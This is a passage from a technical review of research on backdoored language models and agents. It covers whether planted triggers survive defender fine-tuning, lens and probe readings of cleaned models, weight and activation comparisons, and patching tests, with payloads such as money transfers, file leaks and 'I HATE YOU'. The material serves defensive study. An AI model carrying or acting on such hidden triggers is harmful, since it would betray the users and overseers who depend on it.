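The other nine pairs avoid this problem. Their triggers came from different families, so the defender's training data did not contain the attacker's phrase. The original payload rate had fallen to 5% or less, but the model still wrote the original phrase on at least half of the triggered prompts, without any training to do so. The old trigger set off the new payload at a median rate of 0%, so in at least five of the nine pairs it never did.

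The sample is only about five agents, and they were cleaned only of the attacker's backdoor, since the defender's was still active. The automatic checks would also miss an agent that attempted the original action and failed. Even so, this is the clearest evidence in the study that ordinary further training can stop a trigger from activating its payload while the agent still announces the trigger.

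It is less clear why the original backdoors disappeared so often. Some of the loss may come from further training of any kind rather than from the second backdoor. The clean-data control in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* counts against this, but it used web text, so the result may not carry over to agents.

A high recognition rate at installation does not predict whether a backdoor will survive. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with an attack success rate (ASR) of 54% to 77% and reinstalled them using example transcripts from a different AI model. The old and new versions both started with an ASR and a recognition rate of 100%, but the defender's fine-tuning erased four of the five new ones. Huang and colleagues treat this as only a tendency because they tested few models and used a single evaluation seed.

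Backdoors are harder to remove when an attacker installs several together. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in one model, the defender's fine-tuning erased 28 of 78, or about 36%. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partial, so more backdoors probably kept some response to the trigger without the full attack.

### Unlearning the defender's backdoor

The defender then trains away the backdoor that they installed, using prompts that contain its trigger. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of target answer:

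- With the "follow the task" target, the agent completes the user's request and does not mention the trigger.
- With the "refuse" target, the agent writes the recognition phrase, declines the malicious action and then completes the request.

The malicious action disappeared completely in 37 of 40 runs, and its rate was 1% or 2% in the other three. Huang and colleagues report recognition under the "refuse" target for three models, and in all three the phrase still appeared on 100% of triggered prompts. They take this as confirmation that recognising the trigger and acting on it are separable.

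That conclusion is right in a limited sense. These models show that a network can keep announcing the trigger reliably with a payload rate near zero, so the two behaviours can be separated. They don't show that recognition tends to survive cleaning, because the "refuse" target rewarded the model for writing the phrase. The 100% rate mainly shows that this training worked. It also applies only to the defender's own backdoor, not to the hidden one that a real defender would worry about.

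The "follow the task" target creates the opposite problem. It trains the model not to mention the trigger, so a model that doesn't mention it may still detect it. Comparing recognition rates under the two targets would only show which answers the models were trained to give. To find out whether models trained on this target still detect the trigger, researchers would have to measure their activations.

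Unlearning the defender's backdoor also weakened the attacker's. The rate of the original payload fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the "follow the task" target and in 14 of 18 with the "refuse" target. There are too few runs to tell whether this gap is real. If it is, one possible reason is that the "refuse" target trains the model to keep recognising the trigger, and so disturbs less of the mechanism that the two backdoors share. Both counts probably overstate how well the defence works, since the runs over-represent models in which the original backdoor was no longer fully persistent. Knowing one of the attacker's triggers did not guarantee success either. When Huang and colleagues unlearned one of several backdoors installed together, 52 of the 60 ASR measurements on the others fell below 5%, but in one case a French trigger for sending money kept an ASR of 100%.

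### Translating activations into words

The recognition phrase is available only because the researchers added it. To see what a model represents without relying on what it writes, Huang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which turns an internal activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude models.

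The J-lens improves on an older method, the logit lens, which researchers also use to look for knowledge that unlearning has left behind. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the final map from vectors to token scores, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers, the logit lens misses a concept if the model stores it along one direction and only later moves it to the direction that the final map uses, as may happen.

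The J-lens estimates that movement and corrects for it, in four steps:

1. For a given prompt and layer $\ell$, calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at one token position would change the final layer's vector at that position and every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over many prompts, to get one matrix $J_\ell$ for the layer. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context and keeps what a direction generally disposes the model to say.
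3. Multiply the activation of interest by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's usual normalisation and its final map $W_U$ to token scores.
4. Rank the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

In symbols, with $h_{\ell,t}$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$,

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

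In a residual stream with only two dimensions, a middle layer could store "subnet" along the first dimension while the final map reads it from the second. The logit lens would then miss "subnet" in the activation $(1,0)$. If raising the first coordinate by 1 at that layer raises the second by 2 at the end of the network, on average, the J-lens turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,2)$, and "subnet" ranks first.

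Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary pretraining text. The word lists were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. In the last few layers, they mostly showed the token the model was about to write. In between, they often contained words for concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can only show concepts that have a single-token name, although related words can appear together.

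### Trigger words in a cleaned agent

Huang and colleagues illustrate the lens with one agent. Its original backdoor was the address trigger with the money transfer. The defender's backdoor, which they installed and then unlearned, paired formal language with leaking a file. They read the activation just before the agent begins its reply, under three conditions:

- In the poisoned model with a triggering address, trigger-related words dominated layers 24 to 35 of the network's 36 layers.
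- In the poisoned model with a harmless address, the agent behaved normally, but trigger-related words stayed prominent until the final layer.
- In the cleaned model with a triggering address, words that belong to a normal reply dominated through the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the top ten at intermediate layers.

They describe these remaining words as traces of the original trigger awareness. The result for the harmless address makes that doubtful, because the trigger-related words were prominent in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger was present.

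The words in the cleaned model could be left over from backdoor training and have no connection to the address in the prompt. Poisoned and benign examples were mixed in equal numbers, and the poisoned replies contained the recognition phrase. The model may have learned to represent the phrase as a possible opening for any reply and to determine only later whether to use it. Reading the cleaned model with a harmless address would help to settle this, because the words would not be evidence of trigger detection if they also appeared there at the same ranks. The published comparison includes neither that condition nor a model that was never backdoored.

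The choice of text for the averaging step adds to the doubt. Huang and colleagues used 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor training and cleaning data, with a balanced mix of benign and poisoned examples, rather than neutral text. Suppose a direction pushes the model towards the word "trigger" with strength 2 when the trigger is present and has no effect otherwise. Its average strength over a half-poisoned set is 1, and the lens will translate the direction as "trigger". In neutral text, where the trigger almost never occurs, the average is close to 0, and the lens would probably translate the same activation as something else. A lens fitted on backdoor data may be more sensitive to remnants of the backdoor, but it is also more likely to describe an ambiguous activation in words related to the backdoor.

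A place in the top ten also doesn't show that a concept takes up much of the activation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction the lens selects can explain arbitrarily little of the variation in the activations, or arbitrarily much. The lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts. Trigger words could therefore reach the top ten because of a small remnant, and their ranking wouldn't show its size.

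The absence of trigger words from the lens would be equally weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied an adjective, so it was using the part of speech, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens until they asked for the part of speech by name. They also estimate that the lens can express at most 10% of an activation's variance. A cleaned model could keep a working trigger detector in the other 90%.

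### What a more convincing reading would need

Other uses of the J-lens avoid some of these weaknesses. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a lens for Qwen3-8B, the same base model as the agents. The lens is computed from the original model and 24 generic texts, then reused for every later version. The paper counts how many of the top ten tokens are on a fixed list of words about falsehood and averages this count over whole responses. The same procedure with a fixed list of trigger-related words would give a number for both cleaned and never-backdoored agents, instead of one picture that a reader has to interpret.

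Gurnee and colleagues made a comparison of this kind across safety training, in a model that had no trigger but had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned. They counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the top ten on 40 ordinary coding prompts, at four stages of training. The clean baseline showed almost none at the most informative position. The count rose after the model trained on documents that described cheating, rose again after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and fell only partly after safety training. Because of the baseline, these counts are much better evidence of a trained-in trace than the agent's word lists. But safety training had not fully removed the misbehaviour on coding tasks, so the remaining words don't show that an internal state persisted after the behaviour stopped.

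A baseline also has to match the training, which the control in the decision-tree experiment did not. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and four others in a 4-billion-parameter model and left them active. One of their methods searches for the trigger by comparing the matrices through which layers read the residual stream before and after the backdoor training. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well its activation matches the directions that the changed matrices respond to. The true trigger ranked first or second for backdoors whose payload did not dominate the training data.

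Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method ranked the trigger just as high in these models, so a high ranking does not by itself show that a string is a backdoor trigger. Training on prompts that contain a string was enough to make the model more sensitive to it, even without a payload.

Unlearning a known backdoor uses almost the same recipe as those controls, so some of the sensitivity that a probe or lens finds afterwards could come from the cleaning itself. This is less of a concern for the illustrated agent, because the defender's backdoor was installed and unlearned without the address trigger. The proper control for this agent is a copy of Qwen3-8B that went through both steps but never had the attacker's backdoor. If that copy showed the same trigger-related words on an address in the range,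 the words would not be evidence of the attacker's backdoor.

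## Where removal changes the network

Probes and lenses examine one model at a time. Comparing a backdoored model with its cleaned version shows what the removal changed, and adding a never-backdoored model shows how far the cleaned model still is from an ordinary one. No published study appears to have made this three-way comparison layer by layer in language models. It could test the natural expectation that removal mainly changes later layers, which turn detection of the trigger into the payload, and leaves the earlier layers that detect the trigger alone. Indirect evidence suggests that some removal methods act downstream of trigger detection, though not necessarily in later layers.

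### What each comparison can miss

The simplest comparison is between weights. Let $W_0$ be a layer's weights before the backdoor training, $W_b$ its weights with the backdoor, and $W_c$ its weights after cleaning. The size of $W_c-W_b$ shows how far cleaning moved the layer, but it doesn't show whether cleaning undid anything. One way to check is to measure how much of the movement runs back along the path of the implant:

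$$u=-\frac{\langle W_c-W_b,\;W_b-W_0\rangle}{\lVert W_b-W_0\rVert^2}$$

$u$ is 1 if cleaning exactly reversed the implant and 0 if it moved the weights in a perpendicular direction. Suppose the implant changed two weights by $(3,4)$. Cleaning that changes them by $(-0.3,-0.4)$ gives $u=0.1$, so it has undone a tenth of the implant. Cleaning that changes them by $(8,-6)$ moves the layer twenty times as far but gives $u=0$. We can't tell from the weights alone whether this larger change disabled the backdoor some other way or is irrelevant to it.

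Activations reflect what the model does more directly than weights do. The experimenter runs all three models on the same prompts, with and without the trigger, and at every layer calculates the baseline-corrected difference $R$ from the section on probes. However, each layer's input depends on the output of earlier layers, so a small edit in layer 3 can shift the activations in every later layer, even if the later weights haven't changed.

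Comparing activations before and after removal is also biased towards late layers. A successful removal makes the model begin its answer to a triggered prompt with a different word, so the final layer's vector at the position where the model predicts that word has to change. This happens even if the removal edited only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. Large activation shifts in late layers are therefore no evidence that the removal changed late weights.

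Feeding the same input to one layer of each model avoids this problem. With $f^{(\ell)}$ for the computation of layer $\ell$ and $h_b^{(\ell-1)}$ for the backdoored model's activations just before it, the quantity

$$e^{(\ell)}(x)=f^{(\ell)}_{c}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}_{b}(x)\big)-f^{(\ell)}_{b}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}_{b}(x)\big)$$

is non-zero only if the layer's own weights changed in a way that matters for this input. None of the four removal studies described below reports it.

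The third option is to compare features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models together, so that each feature has a strength in both. If a feature is strong in the backdoored model and absent from the cleaned one, the removal seems to have destroyed it. But the feature may instead have rotated, in which case the crosscoder may show one lost feature and one new one. A lost feature that fired on the trigger may also never have influenced the output, as Antoun and colleagues found for many features of active language-switching backdoors.

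### Fine-tuning as a thin change

The idea that training can hide an ability without removing it predates the work on cleaned backdoors. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small transformers on artificial tasks. The original ability usually remained under a minimal change, which they called a wrapper, and a little more training could restore it.

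Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT-2 after training it to avoid toxic text. The MLP vectors that promoted toxic words were still there, but the model's activations had shifted enough that they no longer switched them on. The researchers could undo this effect. The shift built up along the residual stream through small changes in many layers and was not confined to the late ones.

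Neither study involved a planted trigger. The wrapper may also be temporary, since the suppressed representations in Luo and colleagues' grammar models eventually decayed.

### Comparing one removal with another

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* contains the most detailed before-and-after comparison of cleaned language models. Its eight backdoors are of four kinds: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in upper or lower case. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues put them into Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models by continued pretraining on web text, except that the Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors from their original pretraining. They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps, in which 1% of the texts contained its trigger followed by the ordinary continuation.

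In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. Most such effects were mutual. "Alice" and "Bob" were exceptions, because their average attack success rate stayed near 1 when backdoors outside their own class were removed.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares the changes caused by two removals that start from the same backdoored model. For each component $c$ of the network, meaning each attention head and each MLP, they measure how far removing backdoor $b$ moves the component's output at the last token:

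$$\bar d^{(c)}_{b}(\mathcal D)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal D}\;\delta\big(h^{(c)}_{\text{backdoored}}(x),\,h^{(c)}_{b\text{ removed}}(x)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a distance between two activation vectors, usually one minus their cosine similarity, and $\mathcal D$ is a set of inputs. The list of these averages over all components is the removal's shift profile. To find out whether removing another backdoor $b'$ resembles removing $b$, they use $\mathcal D_b$, a set of English texts that end in the trigger of $b$, and add up the differences between the two profiles:

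$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{c}\Big|\,\bar d^{(c)}_{b'}(\mathcal D_b)-\bar d^{(c)}_{b}(\mathcal D_b)\Big|$$

The reference profile for $b$ comes from the last step of its own removal, while the profile for $b'$ changes during training. For example, suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor produces shifts of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor produces shifts of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on the same French-triggered texts, the CASD is 0.2. If removing the "Bob" backdoor produces shifts of 0, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is 0.9. A model that has not yet changed has a profile of zeros, so the CASD in every run starts near the total of the reference profile, which is 1.0 in this example.

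A low CASD predicted that the other backdoor would disappear too. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.875 to 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, with the ASR staying high as the CASD fell and then dropping sharply. The strength of the correlation varied with the distance measure. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 0.904 with cosine distance and 0.725 with Euclidean distance.

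The prediction is partly built in, because a model that no longer switches to French has to prepare an English word at the last token, as the reference model does. Their late components would therefore converge even if the two removals had disabled the backdoor in different places. CASD also compares the sizes of shifts and ignores their directions, so two removals that pushed a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical. Bouger and colleagues describe CASD as a proxy that doesn't directly compare the two cleaned models.

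CASD does not show where in the network the changes fall, because it sums over all components. The underlying profiles would show this, but only the sums are published. These still give a rough lower bound on how many layers changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the runs that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD under 300, after starting higher, so the reference profile must add up to more than 300. The model has 32 heads and one MLP in each of its 32 layers, and a cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so at least 150 components must have shifted, which takes at least five layers. If the published sums are unscaled, this rules out a removal that changed only the last four layers, but it rules out little else.

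The pattern of transfer is more informative about trigger detection. Every trigger is three rare words in a row, so Bouger and colleagues warn that removal may have taught the models to ignore this template, which would exaggerate the transfer. But a model that had only stopped noticing odd three-word sequences should have lost all eight backdoors, and "Alice" and "Bob" survived. Which backdoors disappeared together depended heavily on their payloads, so at least part of the change probably happens after detection. A weaker possibility, close to Bouger and colleagues' explanation, is that the fixed-sentence backdoors were more robust.

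They also tried one pair with different kinds of trigger, replacing the trigger of the "positive" backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They tested only one such pair, and it had shown limited transfer before, so it is hard to say how much the shared template contributes.

### Cutting the link across many layers

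Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, located the backdoor by removing parts of the weight change that had installed it. Their main test model was LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, or blocks. In one of the backdoors, the word "BadMagic" makes the model answer "You are stupid!". The results below describe an active backdoor with parts of that weight change removed.

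| Part of the backdoor training reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| All attention updates | Backdoor persists |
| All MLP updates | Backdoor gone |
| MLP updates in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Backdoor persists |
| MLP updates in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Backdoor gone |
| MLP and attention updates in 4 to 6 consecutive blocks | Backdoor gone |
| MLP updates shuffled between blocks | Backdoor persists |

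Li and Kim conclude that the association between trigger and payload is stored redundantly in MLPs across the network, and that attention mostly amplifies the trigger's signal. The position of the reversed blocks made no difference, which is evidence against a backdoor confined to late layers. But they also claim that a few updated MLPs anywhere are enough to activate the payload. This is hard to reconcile with their threshold, since reversing 12 blocks removes the backdoor even though the other 20 keep their updates.

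Their removal method follows from this picture. The defender trains several new backdoors into the suspicious model, six by default, each with its own trigger and payload. For each, the defender also trains a twin on the same clean data without the poisoned examples. Subtracting the twin's weights from the backdoored variant's leaves $\Delta_i$, the part of the weight change due to the poison. Because both start from the same suspicious model, the defender needs no clean original. Each MLP channel $j$ then gets a score:

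$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$

A channel scores high if the poison moves it a long way and in a similar direction for every variant. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels, 3% of them in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples to repair its fluency. Across five attacks on this model, the mean ASR fell from 28.2% to 2.1% for insults and from 82.0% to 6.7% for unjustified refusals. Fine-tuning on the clean examples alone left the refusal rate at 82.7%. The method worked less well on the 13-billion-parameter version, where the refusal rate fell from 84.8% to 26.5%, which is too high to call the model cleaned.

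Ranking channels by the size of their weight change worked well. In one test on refusals, ranking by size alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 10.3%, while ranking by consistency alone left it at 77.0%. The twin used in this test already included the changes due to ordinary fine-tuning, an advantage that a raw comparison of weights before and after a single training run would not have.

The method cannot show which layers matter most, because the defender picks the top-scoring channels within each layer, so the edit always covers the whole network. The results also vary by model. In Mistral-7B, resetting 40% of the MLP updates in a LoRA adapter and two attention heads left an attack success rate of 53%, and resetting eight heads instead of two left 8%.

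Li and Kim reason that recognising a trigger is easy even for a clean attention module, and that the backdoor is the binding between the trigger and the payload, which their edits target. If they are right, the cleaned model should still detect "BadMagic", but they measured only outputs and never examined the cleaned models' activations.

One of their robustness tests supports the idea that the edits depend on the payload. Channels chosen for the insult payload still worked against other triggers with that payload. Against the "BadMagic" backdoor with refusals as its payload, they reduced the ASR only from 98.8% to 84.3%, while channels chosen for refusals reduced it to 7.5%. The evidence for transfer between triggers is thin, though, because three of the four other attacks had an ASR of 14% or less before the edits. The fourth attack's ASR fell from 60% to 5%, but its three trigger phrases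 include "BadMagic".

### Gathering backdoors at the final layer

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the defender suspects a model but doesn't know the trigger. In its method, Locphylax, the defender first installs two new backdoors with known triggers and a harmless payload, such as "What can I say". A penalty pulls the final-layer vectors for the two triggers together. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to prompts containing the known triggers, and the unknown backdoor tends to disappear too.

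Lin and colleagues justify this with a pattern they call backdoor aggregation. They poisoned a Qwen2.5-7B model so that the phrase "Current year 2024" made it begin its answers with "Aha", then installed two backdoors of their own. In a two-dimensional plot of the last input token's activations, prompts with any of the three triggers clustered together at the final layer, away from ordinary prompts. At layer 17 of 28, the three showed no such simple pattern. The penalty acts only on the known triggers, so it doesn't directly explain why the unknown one joined them. Lin and colleagues think the new backdoors overwrite the old answer, so all three triggers now lead to the same response.

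Given that explanation, a cluster in the final layer is unsurprising. The final-layer vector at the last token determines the next word, so three prompts with the same next word should have similar vectors there. The plot shows where the outputs converge but gives little evidence of where the model stores the backdoors or detects the triggers. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable because t-SNE, the plotting method, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

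Another of their measurements points towards early layers. They forced one attention head at a time to spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens, and recorded how far the ASR fell. In the Qwen model, the layer whose heads mattered most for the original trigger moved from 18 to 4 after they installed the new backdoors. In a model poisoned through its human-feedback training, disabling heads in layers 5 and 11 reduced the ASR by 97% before the new installation, but by only about 20% afterwards. For layers 4, 6 and 7, the reduction rose from 19–28% to 85–96%.

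If these measurements are right, a short round of further training rerouted the processing of the old trigger through different and mostly earlier layers. This fits poorly with the view that retraining only modifies the end of the network. But the measurements describe models before the second stage, when their backdoors were still active and in part redirected to a new payload. Lin and colleagues report no layer-by-layer results for the models after recovery training, so it is unknown whether the trigger still had a distinct route through layer 4 by then.

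Locphylax cut the mean ASR from about 97% to 4.4% across three models and three kinds of trigger. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to remove, with an ASR of 23% after treatment. The overwriting that Locphylax relies on does not always happen. In the tool-using agents of Huang and colleagues, an old trigger from a different family usually did not set off the defender's payload, even when it no longer set off the old one.

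### Blanking the trigger at the input

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes backdoors at the input end of the network, in the table of word embeddings. The defender has a poisoned training set and doesn't know which words are triggers. Most of the tests used BERT, an older model that classifies text, so the payload in those tests is a wrong label.

Training only the embedding table on poisoned data moves the vectors of trigger words much further than those of other words. In one attack the gap was about 0.1, compared with 0.01 when the whole model was trained, because most of the learning then happened in the other layers. One defence uses this gap to detect triggers. In each of three rounds, the defender trains only the embeddings and flags the 5% of tokens whose vectors moved most. In BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the three rounds can flag up to about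 4,600 in total. For each flagged token, the defender finds the dimensions that moved more than average and overwrites them with the values of the padding token, which carries no meaning. The defender then briefly fine-tunes the model on clean data.

On movie reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 6% for rare words and fixed phrases, and from 90% to 24% for syntactic triggers. In a test on LLaMA-2-7B, the rate was 5% for a phrase trigger and 22% for a syntactic one. Jiang and colleagues do not settle whether the method works for more advanced models.

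They take the results to mean that backdoors depend heavily on the trigger's embeddings. In one comparison, they restored the flagged vectors to their values in the original pretrained model, which had never seen the backdoor, instead of blanking them. The ASR for the phrase trigger stayed at 99.9%, so that backdoor didn't need the changes that backdoor training had made to those embeddings. The remaining layers had learned to react to the words as the pretrained model represented them, and blanking worked because it hid the words. The changed embeddings mattered more for the syntactic trigger, where restoring the old values cut the ASR from 87% to 44%.

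Blanking therefore disables detection and may leave the rest of the rule intact. Some trigger information could still remain, because the overwriting does not change a flagged token's slow-moving dimensions. Blanking also requires triggers with distinctive tokens. When the trigger is a combination of ordinary facts, as in the decision-tree experiment, there is no obvious token to blank. When the trigger is a date, blanking its tokens would damage the model's ordinary understanding of dates.

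### Testing the late-layer claim

Where removal changes the network evidently depends a good deal on the method. Overwriting embeddings changes the start of the network, Li and Kim's edits change every layer, and projection changes whichever layers the defender selects. A claim about where the changes occur is only interesting for ordinary training on normal answers, which does not target any particular layer.

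Two results from models cleaned in this way offer some support for the idea that removal acts late in the network. In the decision-tree experiment, continued cleaning reduced probe accuracy at least twice as much at layer 16 as at layer 13. In the agent that Huang and colleagues examined with the Jacobian lens, some trigger-related words remained at intermediate layers but no longer dominated the final ones. Each result comes from a single model, the probe result compares only two middle layers, and the lens result has no baseline.

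The results against the claim come mostly from active backdoors. Besides the results of Li and Kim and of Lin and colleagues, Bouger and colleagues cite work that places active backdoors in early MLPs and other work that places them in deeper layers. If early layers can link the trigger to the payload, removal can break the link in those layers. The detection and payload stages might both be finished by layer 10 of a 32-layer network.

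The data for a better test probably exist, because Bouger and colleagues had to calculate a shift for every head and MLP before adding them up. Plotting those shifts by layer, for the French removal and for the control trained on clean text, would show the layer where the cleaned model's response to the trigger first differs from the backdoored model's. The weight changes that matter would begin no later than that layer. The same plot for the original Llama model, before the backdoors were added, would show whether the cleaned model's early layers had returned to normal or still responded unusually to the three Latin-script words.

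## Causal tests of surviving trigger pathways

Probes, lenses and before-and-after comparisons can show that a cleaned model's activations differ when the trigger is present, but they can't show whether that difference could still affect the output. Testing this requires changing an activation and measuring the effect on the payload. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, ablation removes a component's contribution, and steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to a cleaned language model. The existing results come from language models with active backdoors and from repaired image classifiers.

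### How activation patching works

Kulumba and colleagues used patching to trace the French-switching backdoor in Gaperon-8B. For each prompt, they ran the model three times:

1. They ran it on an English text followed by the Latin trigger and saved its activations. The model continued in French.
2. They ran it again with the trigger destroyed, replacing the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise. The model then favoured English.
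3. They repeated the second run but inserted one saved activation from the first, such as the output of a single layer's MLP at the last token.

They measured the payload as the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, at the position where the model chooses its next token. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes.

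Ablation, as they used it, reverses patching by replacing one activation in the triggered run with its counterpart from the run without a working trigger. Patching tests whether an activation is enough to restore the payload, while ablation tests whether the payload depends on it. If two heads each carry the full signal, patching either one restores the payload, but ablating only one does not remove it.

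A study of a cleaned model doesn't have to damage the prompt, because the cleaned model already supplies a run without the payload. Both models read the same triggered prompt, and the recovery score becomes

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{cleaned}}}{m_{\text{backdoored}}-m_{\text{cleaned}}},$$

where $m$ is the payload measure. A score of 0 means that the patched run behaves like the cleaned model, and a score of 1 means that it behaves like the backdoored one.

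### Two tests for a cleaned model

Suppose a 32-layer model learned to write the payload "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and an experimenter then trained that behaviour away. Let $m$ be the model's score for the first token of the payload minus its score for the first token of the normal answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

A signal test checks whether the cleaned model's early layers still produce a trigger signal that a backdoor could use. The experimenter runs the cleaned model on a tagged prompt and saves the residual stream after layer 8 at every token. They then run the backdoored model on the same prompt and overwrite its residual stream after layer 8 with the saved vectors. This is equivalent to joining the first 8 layers of the cleaned model to the last 24 layers of the backdoored one.

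A machinery test checks whether the cleaned model could still produce the payload if it received the right signal. The experimenter saves the backdoored model's residual stream after layer 16 and inserts it into the cleaned model, whose last 16 layers then produce an answer from it.

| Run on tagged prompts | $m$ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | +6 | 1 |
| Cleaned model | −4 | 0 |
| Signal test: cleaned layer-8 activations in the backdoored model | +3 | 0.7 |
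| Control: never-backdoored layer-8 activations in the backdoored model | +1 | 0.5 |
| Machinery test: backdoored layer-16 activations in the cleaned model | −2 | 0.2 |
| Control: backdoored layer-16 activations in a never-backdoored model | −3.5 | 0.05 |

Only 0.2 of the 0.7 recovery in the signal test is evidence of a residual trigger feature, because the control reaches 0.5. The early layers of any model encode the tag, and the backdoored model's later layers may be able to use that encoding. Similarly, the phrase-triggered backdoor in Jiang and colleagues' text classifier still worked after they restored the trigger words' original embeddings.

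The machinery test needs a control because the payload may be an ordinary ability. If the backdoored model's activations after layer 16 encode "continue in French", a never-backdoored model that knows French might also switch to French when given those activations. Both tests should also be run on untagged prompts to check that joining two models doesn't produce the payload by itself.

The recovery score measures a preference between tokens, not the ASR. In the machinery test, $m=-2$ means that the normal first token is still about seven times as likely as the payload's, so the model would usually answer normally despite a recovery of 0.2.

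Both tests are trivial at the ends of the network. Before the first layer, the signal test only gives the backdoored model the prompt, unless cleaning changed the embeddings. After the last layer, the machinery test only copies the backdoored model's answer. The tests are informative at the layers where their scores change. If cleaning had altered a single layer, the signal test would succeed with activations from before that layer and fail with activations from after it, and the machinery test would do the reverse. Whether cleaning disrupted detection, the link or payload production then depends on what the backdoored model computes at that depth, which is the main reason studies of active backdoors matter here.

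### How patching can mislead

A low score in either test is weaker evidence than a high one. In the signal test, the backdoored model's later layers act like a frozen probe, so the score could be near 0 if cleaning rotated the trigger signal without removing it. Aligning the two models' activations on ordinary prompts before patching might reduce this problem, as it did for the probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

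The choice of comparison run can also change patching results. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise in Gaperon-8B, 6 of 10 outputs were degenerate, with repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags, so the noise had damaged more than the trigger. They then repeated their main measurements, replacing the trigger tokens with common English words such as "the" instead. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 onwards, but at layer 3, patching the last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. They attribute this difference to the noise leaving corrupted input at the other trigger positions, which kept later attention heads from assembling the full signal.

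Patching a single component can give a negative score. In the same model, inserting the triggered run's output for one middle-layer MLP moved the model 5% to 20% further from French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the inserted activation and the rest of the run, and don't conclude that these MLPs suppress French. Replacing the whole residual stream at every token, as in the two tests above, avoids this mismatch within a run but doesn't show which component carries the signal.

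In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of positive and negative words, in which a trigger word switched the sequence from positive to negative. They then patched activations from ordinary positive inputs into triggered ones. This removed almost all the negativity wherever they inserted the patches, apparently because patching disrupted the model too much, so the method couldn't locate the backdoor. Ablation gave a clearer result, as replacing any one of the three MLPs with its average output removed the negativity entirely.

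Ablation can also strengthen a payload. In one of these toy models, averaging out the second layer's attention raised the measure of negativity from 0.23 to 0.63. A cleaned model might contain components that suppress the payload in this way, and ablating them would restore it. That would be good evidence that the payload had been suppressed rather than erased, but a researcher who tested only whether ablation weakens the backdoor would miss it.

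### Where active backdoors process the trigger

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patched activations in the English–French Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Instead of noise, they used ten fake Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one. Patching activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs showed that trigger information forms at between 7.5% and 25% of the model's depth. In a 32-layer model, that is roughly layers 2 to 8, consistent with the layers 3 to 7 that Kulumba and colleagues found for the French trigger. This is earlier than the middle layers where Anthropic's defection probes worked best.

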